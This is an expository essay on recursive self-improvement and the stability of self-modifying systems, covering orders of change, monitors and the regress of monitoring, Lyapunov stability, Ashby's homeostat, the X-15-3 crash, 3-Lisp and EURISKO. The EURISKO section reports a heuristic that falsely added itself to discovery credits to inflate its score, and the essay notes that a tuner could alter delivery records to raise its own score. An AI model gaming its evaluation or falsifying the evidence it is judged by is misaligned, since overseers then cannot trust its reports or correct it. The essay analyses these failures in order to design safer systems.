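# Recursive self-improvement and the stability of systems that monitor and rewrite themselves

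## What a self-modifying system changes, and at which order

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system improves itself or builds a better successor, and the result carries out the next improvement. A successor is whichever version exists after a change, whether it is the old program with one line altered or a new program that replaces it. The statistician I. J. Good (1966) gave the best-known version of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

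Good treated the machine as a single thing that gets better. Programs that modify themselves have parts, and the effect of a modification depends largely on which part changes. A chess program that adjusts its opening play makes a much smaller change than one that rewrites the procedure by which it learns openings. A chess program that begins to count draws as wins makes a different kind of change, because it changes its criterion for success.

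Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, describes a system by its rules, mechanisms and criteria. A rule, broadly defined, is any fairly stable structure that governs a class of operations. It need not be written in words or symbols, so the weights of a neural network count. A mechanism is whatever transforms a rule, and a criterion is the standard for judging whether a proposed change is better or worse. In an ordinary machine-learning program, the weights are the rule, the optimizer that adjusts them is the mechanism, and the loss function, which measures error, is the criterion. In a simple system, one component can fill several of these roles, but treating the roles as the same leads to mistakes. A program can give a new answer without changing a rule, and it may well change a rule without changing the way it changes rules.

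### A delivery planner

In an invented example, a firm delivers parcels by van, and a program plans the routes. The program's routing strategy decides which van takes which parcel and in what order, balancing distance against promised delivery times. Every night, a second program, the tuner, revises the strategy based on the day's records. If too many parcels came late, it gives more weight to promised times. Once a month, a third program, the reviewer, compares the tuner's revisions with their results and rewrites the tuner. If the tuner overreacts to single bad days, for example, the reviewer might make it average over a fortnight. The criterion at every level is the same score, the number of parcels delivered on time minus a penalty for every kilometre driven.

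The order of a change is the number of further revisions needed before it affects what the system does. A change to the strategy is order 0 because it alters tomorrow's van routes directly. A change to the tuner is order 1 because it affects no route until the tuner next revises the strategy. A change to the reviewer is order 2 because the reviewer must first revise the tuner, which must then revise the strategy. The definition also allows higher orders.

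A gate is the procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed change before the system adopts it. The planner's gate might replay last month's orders under the old strategy and the proposed one, and adopt the new one only if it scores higher. The score defines what "better" means, and the gate applies that criterion to a particular change using limited evidence. The gate can therefore err even when the criterion is sound, for instance if last month was unusually quiet.

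A gate cannot test a tuner directly by replaying orders, because a tuner makes no deliveries. It has to let the old and new tuners each revise strategies for a while, then compare the resulting strategies. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same arrangement for a program that writes software. A candidate update procedure goes through trial cycles of improvement, and the resulting programs are tested under the same external standard and total budget as before. The number of tests grows quickly at higher orders. If a fair trial of a tuner takes ten revisions of the strategy, and a fair trial of a reviewer takes ten rewrites of the tuner, then judging one reviewer means testing a hundred strategies.

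### Four regimes

Koch sorts changes into four regimes by the deepest thing that they reach.

In the fixed regime, the system acts but its organization stays the same. The planner sends out different vans every morning because the parcels differ, and it may route a van around a closed bridge, but it uses the same strategy each time. Whether a system counts as fixed depends on the timescale. Pulling a hand back from a hot stove looks like a fixed response over one second, but training can alter spinal reflexes over longer periods, so the same nerves no longer count as fixed.

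The local regime covers changes to a rule at the lowest level, while the mechanism and the criterion hold still. The tuner's nightly revisions belong here. Koch's example from psychology is the Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning, which dates from 1972:

ΔV = αβ(λ − V)

V is the strength of an animal's association between, say, a bell and food. Each trial moves V some way towards a ceiling λ, at a speed that α and β set. V changes from trial to trial and the equation never does, which makes V the rule and the equation the mechanism. Training a neural network by gradient descent has the same form:

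θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

The weights θ take a step of size η down the slope of the loss L. Only θ changes.

In the structural regime, the system changes a control rule or a mechanism while the criterion stays fixed. The reviewer's rewriting of the tuner is a structural change, and any rewriting of the reviewer would be too, since this regime covers every order from 1 upwards. A standard laboratory example is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards by colour until the experimenter, without warning, starts to mark colour wrong and shape right. Switching to the new rule reorganizes the whole task instead of only strengthening or weakening one association. Researchers have also trained recurrent networks (networks that carry an internal state forward in time) until that internal activity works as a second learning procedure. Koch places this in the local regime, despite its resemblance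 to a structural change, for as long as the inner procedure stays the same while it adjusts behaviour.

Better routes alone are not enough to tell which of these changes has taken place. Koch proposes a transfer test, in which the planner is moved to several new cities. If only the strategy has changed, the planner will start from different routes and then improve much as it always did. If the tuner has changed, the planner will improve differently than before across the new cities.

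The evaluative regime begins when the system changes its own criterion, as the planner would if it started to subtract drivers' overtime from the score. The score doesn't belong to any one order, because it applies to changes at all of them. Changing it also raises a problem, because the new score has to be approved using either the old score or some further standard. Koch finds no uncontroversial artificial example. When developers reshape a reward function or train a model on human ratings, the standard comes from the developers. The human cases are suggestive at best. For example, a person may choose an experience knowing that it will change what they want, without being able to predict how. Koch treats the regime as a research hypothesis for both people and machines.

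Most machine learning never leaves the local regime, and Pu and colleagues set an exacting test for what deserves the name of recursive self-improvement. They write *h* for the learned policy (the planner's strategy), *B* for the choices that govern how learning proceeds (the tuner) and *U* for the procedure that revises those choices (the reviewer). With *E* for new experience, *F* for feedback on performance and earlier attempts, and *A* for the learning process, one cycle runs:

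hₜ₊₁ = A(Bₜ, hₜ, Eₜ₊₁)

(Bₜ₊₁, Uₜ₊₁) = Uₜ(Bₜ, hₜ₊₁, Fₜ₊₁)

*U* appears on both sides of the second line because the procedure produces its own replacement, which runs the next cycle. Ordinary machine learning changes only *h*. Meta-learning and automated machine learning also change *B*, but through a fixed procedure written by their designers. Only a few recent programs have editable improvers, which lets them change *U* as well. The delivery planner fails this test because its reviewer never changes, but it meets the wider definition of recursive self-improvement because a rewritten tuner carries out the next improvement.

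### Where the system ends

Whether a system modifies itself depends on what one counts as the system. Gradient training is the clearest example. An optimizer outside the network changes its weights, so the network alone does not modify itself, but the network and optimizer together do. Koch accepts either description as long as the analyst states the system's boundary and keeps to it.

The boundary of the delivery planner can be drawn in several places. The strategy alone does not modify itself, because the tuner modifies it. The strategy and tuner together form a self-modifying system in the local regime, and adding the reviewer brings in the structural regime. If the boundary also included the manager who sets the score, the firm would be a system that revises its own criterion, but the software would have gained no new ability. Koch makes the general point that a wider boundary defines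 a different object and does not give the original part a stronger form of self-modification.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement differently. It covers agents that consist of a large language model and a scaffold, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around the model. An update counts as self-improvement if the signal behind it comes from the agent's own operation and the update lasts, which excludes anything the agent holds only in working memory for the current task. The agent can improve itself directly, by editing its scaffold, or indirectly, when an outside optimizer updates the model's weights using data from the agent's behaviour. Koch would count the indirect route as modification from outside, unless the optimizer lies within the system's boundary.

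Ren and colleagues focus on where the signal comes from, while Koch focuses on where the mechanism sits. Either usage is workable, but Koch's is more useful for questions of stability because it requires the analyst to list which parts the system can rewrite and which it cannot.

### Blind and reflexive change

Koch distinguishes the depth of a change from the role that the system's representation of itself plays in causing it. A change is reflexive when such a representation helps bring it about, and blind when the system alters a part without representing either the part or the alteration.

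Suppose the tuner follows a formula that raises the weight on promised times by a fixed amount for every late parcel. The tuner contains no description of the strategy, so its revisions are blind. Suppose instead that it has a model of the strategy, which shows two half-empty vans being sent over the same bridge every Friday. If the tuner removes the rule responsible because of what the model shows, that revision is reflexive. In an intermediate case, the planner prints an accurate account of its own strategy every evening, but no part of the program uses it. The account represents the strategy but has no causal role, so it doesn't make the planner any more reflexive.

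Depth and reflexivity vary independently. A reviewer that tried random variants of the tuner and kept whichever scored best would make structural changes, but blindly, much as natural selection does. A tuner with a good model of the strategy would make reflexive changes, but only at order 0.

The requirement of a causal role comes from 1980s work on computational reflection. A program in the language 3-LISP could hold a working representation of its own interpreter, the software that executes it, and act on the interpreter through that representation. Koch also warns that an engineer's ability to read and change every weight in a network, which is common, does not show that the network represents its weights or can alter them. Koch considers it largely unestablished that current AI systems have this kind of access to their own internals.

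### Monitoring and control

One part of a system needs information about another to revise it with any success. The usual vocabulary for this comes from research on human memory. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) divided mental processes into an object-level and a meta-level that contains a model of the object-level. They distinguished two relations between the levels: monitoring, in which information flows up from the object-level and updates the model, and control, in which information flows down and causes the object-level to start, continue or stop an action. A student who judges that she has learned a word is monitoring her memory, and if she closes the book as a result, she is controlling her study.

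Control by itself yields no information, so a system needs monitoring as a separate component. A tuner that reset the strategy's weights every night without reading any records would have control without monitoring. The reverse would be a display that showed late parcels only to people with no power to act, an arrangement Nelson and Narens compare to a spy. They also require that the meta-level have a model of the object-level and that the object-level have no model of the meta-level. Two department heads who tell each other about their departments exchange information, but neither is the other's meta-level.

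Control, as Nelson and Narens use the term, is broader than self-modification because it includes changes to the state of a process as well as changes to the process itself. Cancelling one van's afternoon run changes a state and leaves the planner in Koch's fixed regime, but rewriting the rule that scheduled the run moves the planner into the local regime.

A monitor is a part that receives information about how another part is working. The tuner monitors the strategy through the day's records. The reviewer is a higher-order monitor because the tuner it monitors is itself a monitor and a reviser. Nelson and Narens noted that their scheme extends to more than two levels, though they did not need a third. The planner has three levels, and no part of it monitors the reviewer.

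Cognitive architectures are software models of the mind's fixed machinery. *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (Laird, Lebiere and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways they support metacognitive control. Clarion adds separate modules on top of ordinary cognition, while Soar and ACT-R reason about their own processing in the same working memory they use for everything else. *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues, 2025) defines a system as metacognitive if it uses models of itself when interacting with itself, and cites a 2020 survey that found metacognition in only about a third of cognitive architectures.

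## What it means for such a system to be stable

A firm whose delivery planner rewrites its own routing strategy every night will want to know whether the planner is stable. "Stable" has at least five meanings here, and the planner could be stable in any one of these senses but not in another.

### Five senses of the word

Control engineers usually call a system stable if its behaviour stays bounded and disturbances die away. For example, a road closure might raise a delivery planner's late parcels from a dozen a day to fifty, with the number returning to a dozen a week later. This requirement is weak on its own. A planner that kept every van in the depot and delivered nothing would meet it, because no road closure could disturb it.

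Viability means that the system still works after a change and can still detect and undo faults. If the planner's tuner adopts a poor strategy, then reads the week's records and restores the old one, the planner has performed badly for a week but remained viable. Koch argues that the danger grows with the depth of the change. If a local rule is damaged, the system loses a skill, but damage to the mechanism that revises rules can leave it unable to notice or correct later damage. He lists three precautions: analysing the new code without running it, running it in a sandbox (an isolated environment where mistakes do no harm), and using a model to predict its effects. People mostly have to imagine the outcome of a change or try a small part of it in the world, whereas a program can sometimes test a copy of itself. A sandbox test can still mislead if the sandbox differs from the real streets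 or the test uses a poor criterion.

A third demand is that performance never falls from one version to the next. A system can meet this demand for months after losing its viability. Suppose the reviewer speeds up the tuner by deleting the code that reads the records of late parcels. The current strategy is good, so the score holds steady, and the firm discovers that the planner is no longer viable only when a bridge closes and no correction follows.

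A system has goal stability if its successors pursue the same goals as the original, but its behaviour can still swing wildly. A tuner that adjusts van dispatch every night might pursue the same score for years and still overcorrect, sending too many vans to a district on Monday, too few on Tuesday and far too many on Wednesday. The theorems on goal stability concern whether an agent would choose to keep its goals, not whether it can achieve them.

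The fifth sense is that the system can still learn from data, so that later versions find patterns in the records that hold on days they have not seen. If the manager scored the planner on fuel economy instead of punctuality, goal stability would fail, but the planner might learn to save fuel as quickly as it once learned to be punctual. The ability to learn can also disappear while everything else seems to work. Suppose repeated revisions give the strategy so many adjustable weights that it can fit any month of records exactly. It then scores perfectly on last month's orders whatever they were, so its score is no evidence of how it will do next month. A theorem in statistical learning theory makes this precise by relating learning to the range of strategies that the system could ever reach.

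### Lyapunov's condition

The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov gave bounded behaviour its standard definition in 1892. The definition applies to a state in which a system would stay if undisturbed, such as a marble at rest at the bottom of a bowl. The state is Lyapunov stable if, for any distance ε, however small, there is a distance δ such that a system starting within δ of the state stays within ε of it for ever. It is asymptotically stable if, in addition, a system that starts close enough eventually returns to the state. The marble's resting state meets both conditions if there is friction, but only the first if there is none, because a disturbed marble would then rock for ever.

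Following every possible path of a system is rarely practical. Lyapunov's method is to look for a quantity V, much like energy, that is zero at the resting state and positive everywhere else nearby. The resting state is stable if V never increases as the system runs, and asymptotically stable if V always decreases whenever the system is not at that state.

The planner gives a simple case. Let x be the number of vans by which a district is over- or under-supplied, and suppose that each night the tuner corrects a fraction a of the gap:

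xₜ₊₁ = (1 − a)xₜ

With a = 1, the gap closes in one night. With a = 1.5, the tuner overshoots and turns a shortage of ten vans into a surplus of five. At a = 2, the shortage becomes an equal surplus, and beyond 2 each swing is larger than the last. If V = x², each night multiplies V by (1 − a)², so V shrinks only when a is between 0 and 2.

This analysis assumes that *a* is fixed. In a self-modifying system, *a* changes too, so a quantity that decreases under one setting of *a* may increase under the next.

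### Ashby's homeostat

In the 1940s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that changed its own settings to become stable. He described it in *Design for a Brain* (1952). The homeostat had four units, each with a pivoted magnet. When a magnet was deflected, its unit sent a current to the other units and back to itself, so each magnet's movement affected all four. The connection settings determined whether the magnets settled near the centre after a push or swung to the ends of their range.

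Each unit also had a stepping switch with 25 positions, wired to values that Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. When a unit's magnet stayed too far from the centre for too long, a relay advanced the switch, giving the unit a new random setting. The switches kept stepping until the magnets settled. With four switches, the machine could try 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. When Ashby reversed one of the connections by hand, the magnets usually moved to their limits, and the homeostat tried new combinations until one kept the magnets stable with the connection still reversed.

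Ashby called this property ultrastability. An inner loop acts on the world continuously. An outer loop changes the inner loop's settings only when certain essential variables, such as an animal's temperature or blood sugar, leave their limits. The outer loop works without diagnosing what went wrong, so its changes are blind in Koch's sense, and they stop as soon as the essential variables are back in range. The homeostat therefore served only to keep its behaviour within bounds, and it did not search for a better setting once it had found a tolerable one.

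Random search also becomes very slow as a system grows, as Ashby discussed at length. Suppose a machine has twenty parts, each with an even chance of landing on a workable setting on each trial. If all twenty must succeed on the same trial, the machine needs about a million trials on average. If each part can keep a workable setting while the others search, forty are enough on average, even when the parts search one after another.

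### A monitor that adjusts the correction

An outer loop that keeps searching for improvements behaves differently. For example, a monitor could multiply the tuner's a by 1.5 after every night the gap shrinks and halve it after every night the gap grows. This is a natural rule for speeding up a correction that seems to be working. The first nine nights run as follows, starting from a = 0.5 and a gap of 100 vans, with shortages and surpluses both counted as positive gaps.

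| Night | a | Gap multiplied by | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 1.125 | 0.125 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 1.69 | 0.69 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 1.53 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 1.27 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| 7 | 1.90 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 2.85 | 1.85 | 0.73 |
| 9 | 1.42 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

The gap is stable and tends to zero, even though the setting that controls it, a, is not stable. Every night's result raises or lowers a, so it never settles, and it repeatedly enters the range where the gap grows. After each bad night, a falls to between 1 and 1.5. One or two good nights follow before the next bad one, and they always more than undo the growth from the bad night, so each cycle leaves the gap at no more than two-thirds of its earlier size.

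If the monitor acts only every tenth night, each setting lasts ten nights. A stay at 2.53 then multiplies the gap about 71-fold (1.53 to the tenth power), and a stay at 2.85 multiplies it more than 460-fold. Without new disturbances, the gap would still tend to zero, because the good settings also last ten nights and shrink it enormously. In practice, disturbances keep arriving. If a district falls one van short just as a stay at 2.53 begins, the error reaches 71 vans before the monitor acts, which may be more vans than the firm owns.

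Lyapunov's definition allows such excursions. It requires only that the system stay within any given limit after a small enough disturbance, and the disturbance may have to be extremely small. Whether the system survives the excursion is a question of viability.

Capping a at, say, 1.8 would remove the problem, because the gap would then shrink every night no matter how rarely the monitor acted. But choosing the cap requires knowing that the danger begins at 2, and that threshold depends on the world as well as on the tuner. If each correction had twice the effect the tuner expected, the danger would begin at 1.

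### Why the two loops run at different speeds

Adaptive control, the branch of engineering concerned with controllers that adjust their own settings, usually makes the outer loop much slower than the inner one, although the ten-night example may suggest that an outer loop should always act as fast as possible. One reason is that the effect of a new setting takes time to appear, and an outer loop that acts too early evaluates the setting using errors left over from the previous one. A homeostat whose switches stepped too quickly would move off good settings before the magnets had time to return to the centre.

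Switching quickly between settings can also make a system unstable even when each setting is stable by itself. For example, a system might have two errors, x and y, and two settings, P and Q. At each step under P, x becomes twice the old y, and y becomes zero. Under Q, y becomes twice the old x, and x becomes zero. Either setting removes both errors if it stays in place for two steps. But if the system starts with x = 0 and y = 1 and alternates between the settings, beginning with P, then x is 2 after the first step, y is 4 after the second, and x is 8 after the third. The error keeps doubling without limit. An outer loop that held each setting for at least two steps would prevent this growth.

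When the outer loop is slow enough, engineers can analyse the inner loop as though its settings were fixed, and then treat the settings as a separate, slowly changing system. Many guarantees require something to change slowly. For example, Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky show in *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling* that their adaptive controller keeps a system's behaviour bounded when the commands the system must follow vary slowly enough.

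A slow outer loop is safe only if the settings it holds are stable. Designers can restrict it to settings already shown to be stable, or keep the search for better settings slow but add a fast alarm that triggers a switch away from a setting as soon as errors grow. They get a stronger guarantee if they can find a single V that decreases under every setting the outer loop could choose, because the system is then stable however fast the settings change. No such V exists for P and Q, since alternating them makes the error grow.

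The economist Herbert Simon described a related kind of separation in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system nearly decomposable when the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. His example was a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. The cubicles in one room soon reach nearly the same temperature, but differences between rooms last much longer. An observer can therefore study one room on its own over a short period, and can treat each room as having a single temperature over a long one.

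Koch draws on Simon to explain that a hierarchy helps a system that modifies itself because weak links between its parts limit how quickly a local change can spread. If the planner ran two districts with separate vans, a bad revision in one would show up there first, and the tuner could undo it before the other district suffered. If both districts shared the same few vans, the revision would disrupt both at once.

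### The crash of X-15-3

The X-15 was an American rocket aircraft that pilots flew to the edge of space between 1959 and 1968. One of the three aircraft, X-15-3, had a controller called the Honeywell MH-96 that adjusted its own gains. A gain is the strength of a correction, in this case how far the tail surfaces turn for a given error in the aircraft's rate of rotation. The gain corresponds to a in the planner example. The MH-96 modified itself very little by the standards of recursive self-improvement. It altered a few numbers by a rule that never changed, which places it in Koch's local regime.

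NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains the rule the MH-96 used to set its gains. High gains made the aircraft follow the pilot's commands closely, but above a critical value the control loop became unstable. The MH-96 therefore raised each gain until the loop began to oscillate slightly, then adjusted it to keep the oscillation small. Engineers did not need to know the aerodynamics accurately in advance, and the aircraft responded in nearly the same way over most of its range of speeds and altitudes. The system flew 65 times, and NASA judged X-15-3 superior to the two aircraft with conventional fixed-gain systems for flights out of the atmosphere, largely because its higher gains damped out oscillations earlier in re-entry.

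In practice the gains often strayed from the critical value. At high altitude the tail surfaces had almost no air to push against, so the controller raised the gains to their maximum. As the aircraft descended into thicker air, the surfaces regained their effect, which lowered the critical value. The gains should have dropped too, but slack in the mechanical linkage delayed the oscillation that would have brought them down. Large or sudden commands from the pilot could cause a worse error by saturating the electronics and masking the oscillation that the gain changer measured, so that it raised the gain when it should have lowered it. The oscillation then grew until the surfaces were moving as fast as their actuators allowed, after which it sustained itself. The system also lacked near-decomposability because pitch and roll used the same tail surfaces, so saturation in one could take away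 control of the other. On two flights the aircraft became briefly uncontrollable in roll.

High gain could cause oscillation even without adaptation. Tremant (1962), in *Operational Experiences and Characteristics of the X-15 Flight Control System*, had already reported such an oscillation, mainly in roll, with the earlier system that the MH-96 replaced. The MH-96 added a mechanism that adjusted gains toward high values and could set them incorrectly.

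On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took X-15-3 to about 266,000 feet. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight almost second by second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. A minute after launch, the motor of an experimental probe began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Warning lights came on, the pitch and roll dampers disengaged, and the nose drifted to the right. Adams switched to a second stick that fired the small control rockets directly. He apparently forgot to disengage the MH-96 and seems to have misread an attitude display that was in an unusual mode. At 10:34:01 he reported a spin. The aircraft came out of the spin after three turns, at 10:34:30, in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 went into a sustained oscillation that drove the control surfaces to the limits of their travel at their maximum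 rate of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that, and Adams was killed.

Barshi and colleagues attribute the start of the accident to the electrical fault, not the controller. The fault came from equipment that nobody had required to pass environmental tests. They judge that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it at the clear signs of malfunction. They still count the controller, the MH-96, among the contributing factors, because its design let its own failure interfere with the pilot's control. Its decisive part came after the spin, when, on their account, it produced the oscillation whose loads destroyed the aircraft. Disengaging it when Adams changed sticks would probably have prevented that oscillation. NASA's 1971 report describes a slightly different mechanism, in which a loss of damping and control let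 the aircraft's motions after the spin persist until they exceeded its structural limits. The later finding by Barshi and colleagues is more specific and gives the controller a more direct role in the break-up.

NASA re-examined the accident decades later because it was relevant to new aircraft. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) identifies it as the only aerospace accident to that date in which a crew died aboard a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

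Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the aircraft and the MH-96 in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*. They modelled the electrical fault as a sudden 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted in heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and fell into a spin, and the adaptive gains oscillated. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking that had preceded the drift, nor the recovery from the spin, which the team attributed to piloting techniques outside their model. It therefore shows one set of conditions sufficient for a similar loss of control. It is weaker evidence about what happened in 1967, because the 80 per cent loss was an assumption and the sequence of events came from the radio transcript.

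The same team then studied how a modern adaptive controller would have performed. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) describes a design based on Lyapunov stability. It combines gains prepared in advance for different flight conditions with an adaptive part that accounts for the limits of the control surfaces. In the earlier paper's version, the controller calculates how much of the error comes from surfaces that have reached their limits and adapts only to the rest, so saturation cannot corrupt the adaptation as it did in the MH-96.

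That controller recovered from the simulated fault and completed the manoeuvre. One simulated fault cannot support the earlier paper's claim that all 200 or so X-15 flights would have been safe with such controllers. The stability proof assumes that the designers know the surfaces' limits and that the fault is a loss of control effectiveness. The real fault also affected the cockpit instruments, and Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, conclude that the instrument, electrical and flight-control failures together affected both the pilot's decisions and the aircraft's motion.

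## The regress of monitors and the part left fixed

The gain changer in X-15-3 could go wrong when the pilot's commands masked the oscillation it measured. A second device that checked the gain changer might have caught the error, but it could also have gone wrong, and so could a third device that checked the second. This regress of monitors threatens any system whose stability depends on one part correcting another.

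### The argument, premise by premise

Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. Any part that revises other parts can be faulty.
2. A fault in a part stays uncorrected unless a monitor watches that part.
3. A monitor is itself a part, and can be faulty too.
4. No part monitors itself, either directly or through a chain of other parts.
5. The system has a finite number of parts.

At least one part therefore has no monitor. Suppose we go from any part to its monitor, then to that monitor's monitor, and so on. This path never returns to a part it has already passed, because self-monitoring is banned. A finite system eventually runs out of new parts, so the path must end. In the delivery planner, it goes from the strategy to the tuner to the reviewer and ends there.

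Any reviser can be faulty, but the risk varies greatly. A ten-line program that restores last week's strategy has far fewer ways to fail than a reviewer that writes new code, and an engineer may be able to prove that the ten lines meet their specification. Even then, the specification could be wrong or the computer could break.

The claim that every part needs its own monitor is much weaker. Ashby's homeostat never checked its connections, because a bad setting anywhere eventually affected the movement of the magnets. An alarm on late parcels would respond the same way to a faulty strategy, tuner or reviewer. A single monitor can therefore cover many parts if it watches results. However, a bad reviewer might take months to affect deliveries, and the alarm would not show which program to repair. The alarm can also fail, and if it fails silently, it looks the same as a working alarm when deliveries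 are on time.

Putting the last monitor outside the system does not end the regress. If the firm's manager watches the reviewer, the manager becomes part of the system, and managers make mistakes too.

The ban on self-monitoring is the least secure premise. Nelson and Narens built something like it into their definitions, which do not allow the object-level to have a model of the meta-level. But an engineer can make two programs check each other. If the tuner also checked the reviewer, every program in the planner would have a monitor, though some faults would still go undetected. For example, if both programs read delivery times from a clock that runs an hour slow, both would count late parcels as on time, and neither would detect the other's error.

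So the argument shows only that a chain of monitors must stop somewhere, loop back on itself or go on for ever, not that a self-modifying system must be unstable. Every design, including present-day ones such as hyperagents and Metaⁿ, does one of these things or combines them. If the chain stops, the system's stability depends on the last part of the chain being sound.

### A loop that runs on finite machinery

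If the reviewer could revise itself, the planner would need no fourth program above it. The reviewer would have to work from a description of itself that continued to match the running program. Maes, in *Computational reflection*, calls this requirement causal connection. Her example is a program that steers a robot arm and stores the arm's position. The arm and the stored position are causally connected if the stored position changes whenever something pushes the arm, and the arm moves whenever the program changes the stored position.

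Both directions matter for self-revision. Suppose the reviewer keeps a file containing its own code. If it edits the file but keeps running as before, the edit has no effect. If an engineer patches the running reviewer but not the file, the next revision will start from a false description.

The computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith built the language 3-Lisp to meet this requirement. His *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp* (1984) compares a reflective program to someone who capsizes a canoe in rapids and swims ashore to work out what went wrong. The canoeist needs an account of what they were doing when the canoe capsized, and their conclusions have to change how they paddle. They also need somewhere to stand while they think, just as the program needs a place from which it can examine its own workings without disturbing them.

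3-Lisp provides all this through its interpreter. Programmers had long written Lisp interpreters in Lisp. Such an interpreter is a complete model of how Lisp programs run, but editing it does not change the real interpreter. In 3-Lisp, an interpreter written in 3-Lisp runs the user's program. A second copy runs the first, a third runs the second, and so on without end.

A program accesses the level above through a reflective procedure, which runs as though it were part of the interpreter. The procedure receives the expressions the program passed to it, the current values of the program's variables, and the continuation, which represents everything the program still has to do. It can inspect or replace any of these. For example, a two-line procedure that throws away the continuation ends the whole computation. Reflective procedures can also use other reflective procedures, so a program can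 change the interpreter that runs its reflective procedures.

No computer can run infinitely many interpreters, but almost all the levels of this tower do the same predictable work. *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages* (des Rivières, 1983) calls a level boring if it processes only the interpreter's own standard code. The user's program is at level 0 and the interpreter that runs it is at level 1. With an ordinary program, every level above 1 is boring. If the program calls a reflective procedure, user code runs at level 1, so level 2 is no longer boring, but the levels above it still are.

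The underlying machine therefore runs one level directly and ignores the boring ones above it. When user code appears a level higher, the machine works out what state the next interpreter would be in if it had been running all along, and moves up. It moves back down when the higher level becomes boring. A program that called for a new level at every level would never finish. Des Rivières accepts this because an ordinary program that calls itself endlessly never finishes either.

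Moving down is the risky step because user code might have left what des Rivières calls a "time bomb" at a higher level, meaning a change that has no effect until later. A machine that had abandoned that level would miss it. 3-Lisp's interpreter reduces the difficulty because each step passes on everything the next one needs, and the interpreter builds up no hidden record of its own. Smith reports that a program of about 50 lines, in a simpler dialect called 2-Lisp, can implement the entire tower. He did not prove that such an implementation is correct, leaving that to later work.

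Those 50 lines are fixed. A 3-Lisp program can alter how any level of the tower behaves, but it cannot rewrite the program that simulates the tower. Maes argues that every reflective system has such a kernel, because a system can change only so much of itself and still run. The self-description covers variables and continuations but omits other things, such as error handling and the recovery of unused memory, so a 3-Lisp program cannot revise those through the tower. Wand and Friedman's *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed* later described the tower without using reflection.

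3-Lisp shows that a system can revise its own reviser without an infinite stack of machinery. It doesn't provide a way to decide which revisions to make, because no interpreter in the tower checks whether a change is an improvement. Maes also warns that reflection moves some control from the programmer to the program. The levels affect one another, and programmers can no longer reliably predict what a program will do from its text.

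### EURISKO and the record of credit

The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO in the early 1980s with a loop of this kind and a way of judging revisions. EURISKO's predecessor, the Automated Mathematician, used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to propose and evaluate mathematical concepts. EURISKO stored its heuristics as Lisp code that other heuristics could edit. A heuristic could therefore produce a new heuristic, which might then revise the one that had produced it.

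EURISKO kept a score for each heuristic and recorded which ones had contributed to a discovery, in order to decide which were worth keeping. One of the heuristics it generated soon reached a very high score. Lenat found that this heuristic waited for others to make valuable discoveries and then added its own name to the list of discoverers. Because the heuristics could edit EURISKO's code, including any ordinary safeguard, Lenat added a small layer of code that they could not change.

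The false credit came from giving the heuristics access to the evidence used to judge them. The planner would have the same weakness if the tuner could edit the delivery records, because the tuner could raise its score by changing the time on a late parcel. Adding monitors that all relied on those records would not fix this. Protecting the records would help, even if every other part of the planner could still be revised.

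EURISKO's user, like its protected code, supported it from outside the loop. Ren and colleagues repeat a 1987 assessment by Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of self-referential learning programs, that EURISKO's practical success depended heavily on its user. The user interpreted its output and removed unproductive heuristics by hand. EURISKO's successes are therefore poor evidence of what a self-revising loop could achieve without supervision.

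### When higher levels stop making a difference

Economists meet the same regress when they model people who cannot work out the best action. A model that assumes such people choose the best method of deciding that their limited time and ability allow seems to give them back the abilities it was meant to take away, because finding the best method may be harder than finding the best action. Assuming instead that they choose the best method of choosing a method only moves the problem up a level.

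Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, responds by continuing the regress transfinitely, which means through every finite level, then to a level after all of those, and further if necessary. The result is a model of all the options the person perceives, including every way of refining those perceptions, such as thinking for another hour or looking for a better way to think. Another level would add nothing, because the options already include choosing how to choose. The person must then pick whichever option seems best, so an economist can assume optimal choice without contradicting limited rationality.

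The theorem applies to the completed regress, which no program could reach by working through the levels one at a time. "Best" also means best as the person perceives it. A firm that underrates a new routing method and sees no point in testing it can satisfy Lipman's condition and still send its vans on inefficient routes for years. His result supports a way of modelling people, but it doesn't show that their decisions are good. In *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, Mongin uses the same regress to question whether optimizing is enough to make a choice rational.

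A working system has to stop at some finite level. Lin (2014) points out that people do this every day, and that the philosophical problem is to explain why stopping is rational. One possible explanation is diminishing returns. Suppose the planner's tuner saves the firm 1,000 kilometres of driving a month, the reviewer saves another 100, and each further level would save a tenth as much as the one below. All the levels above the reviewer would together save at most about 11 kilometres a month. If each extra program cost as much to run each month as 50 kilometres of driving, the firm should stop at the reviewer.

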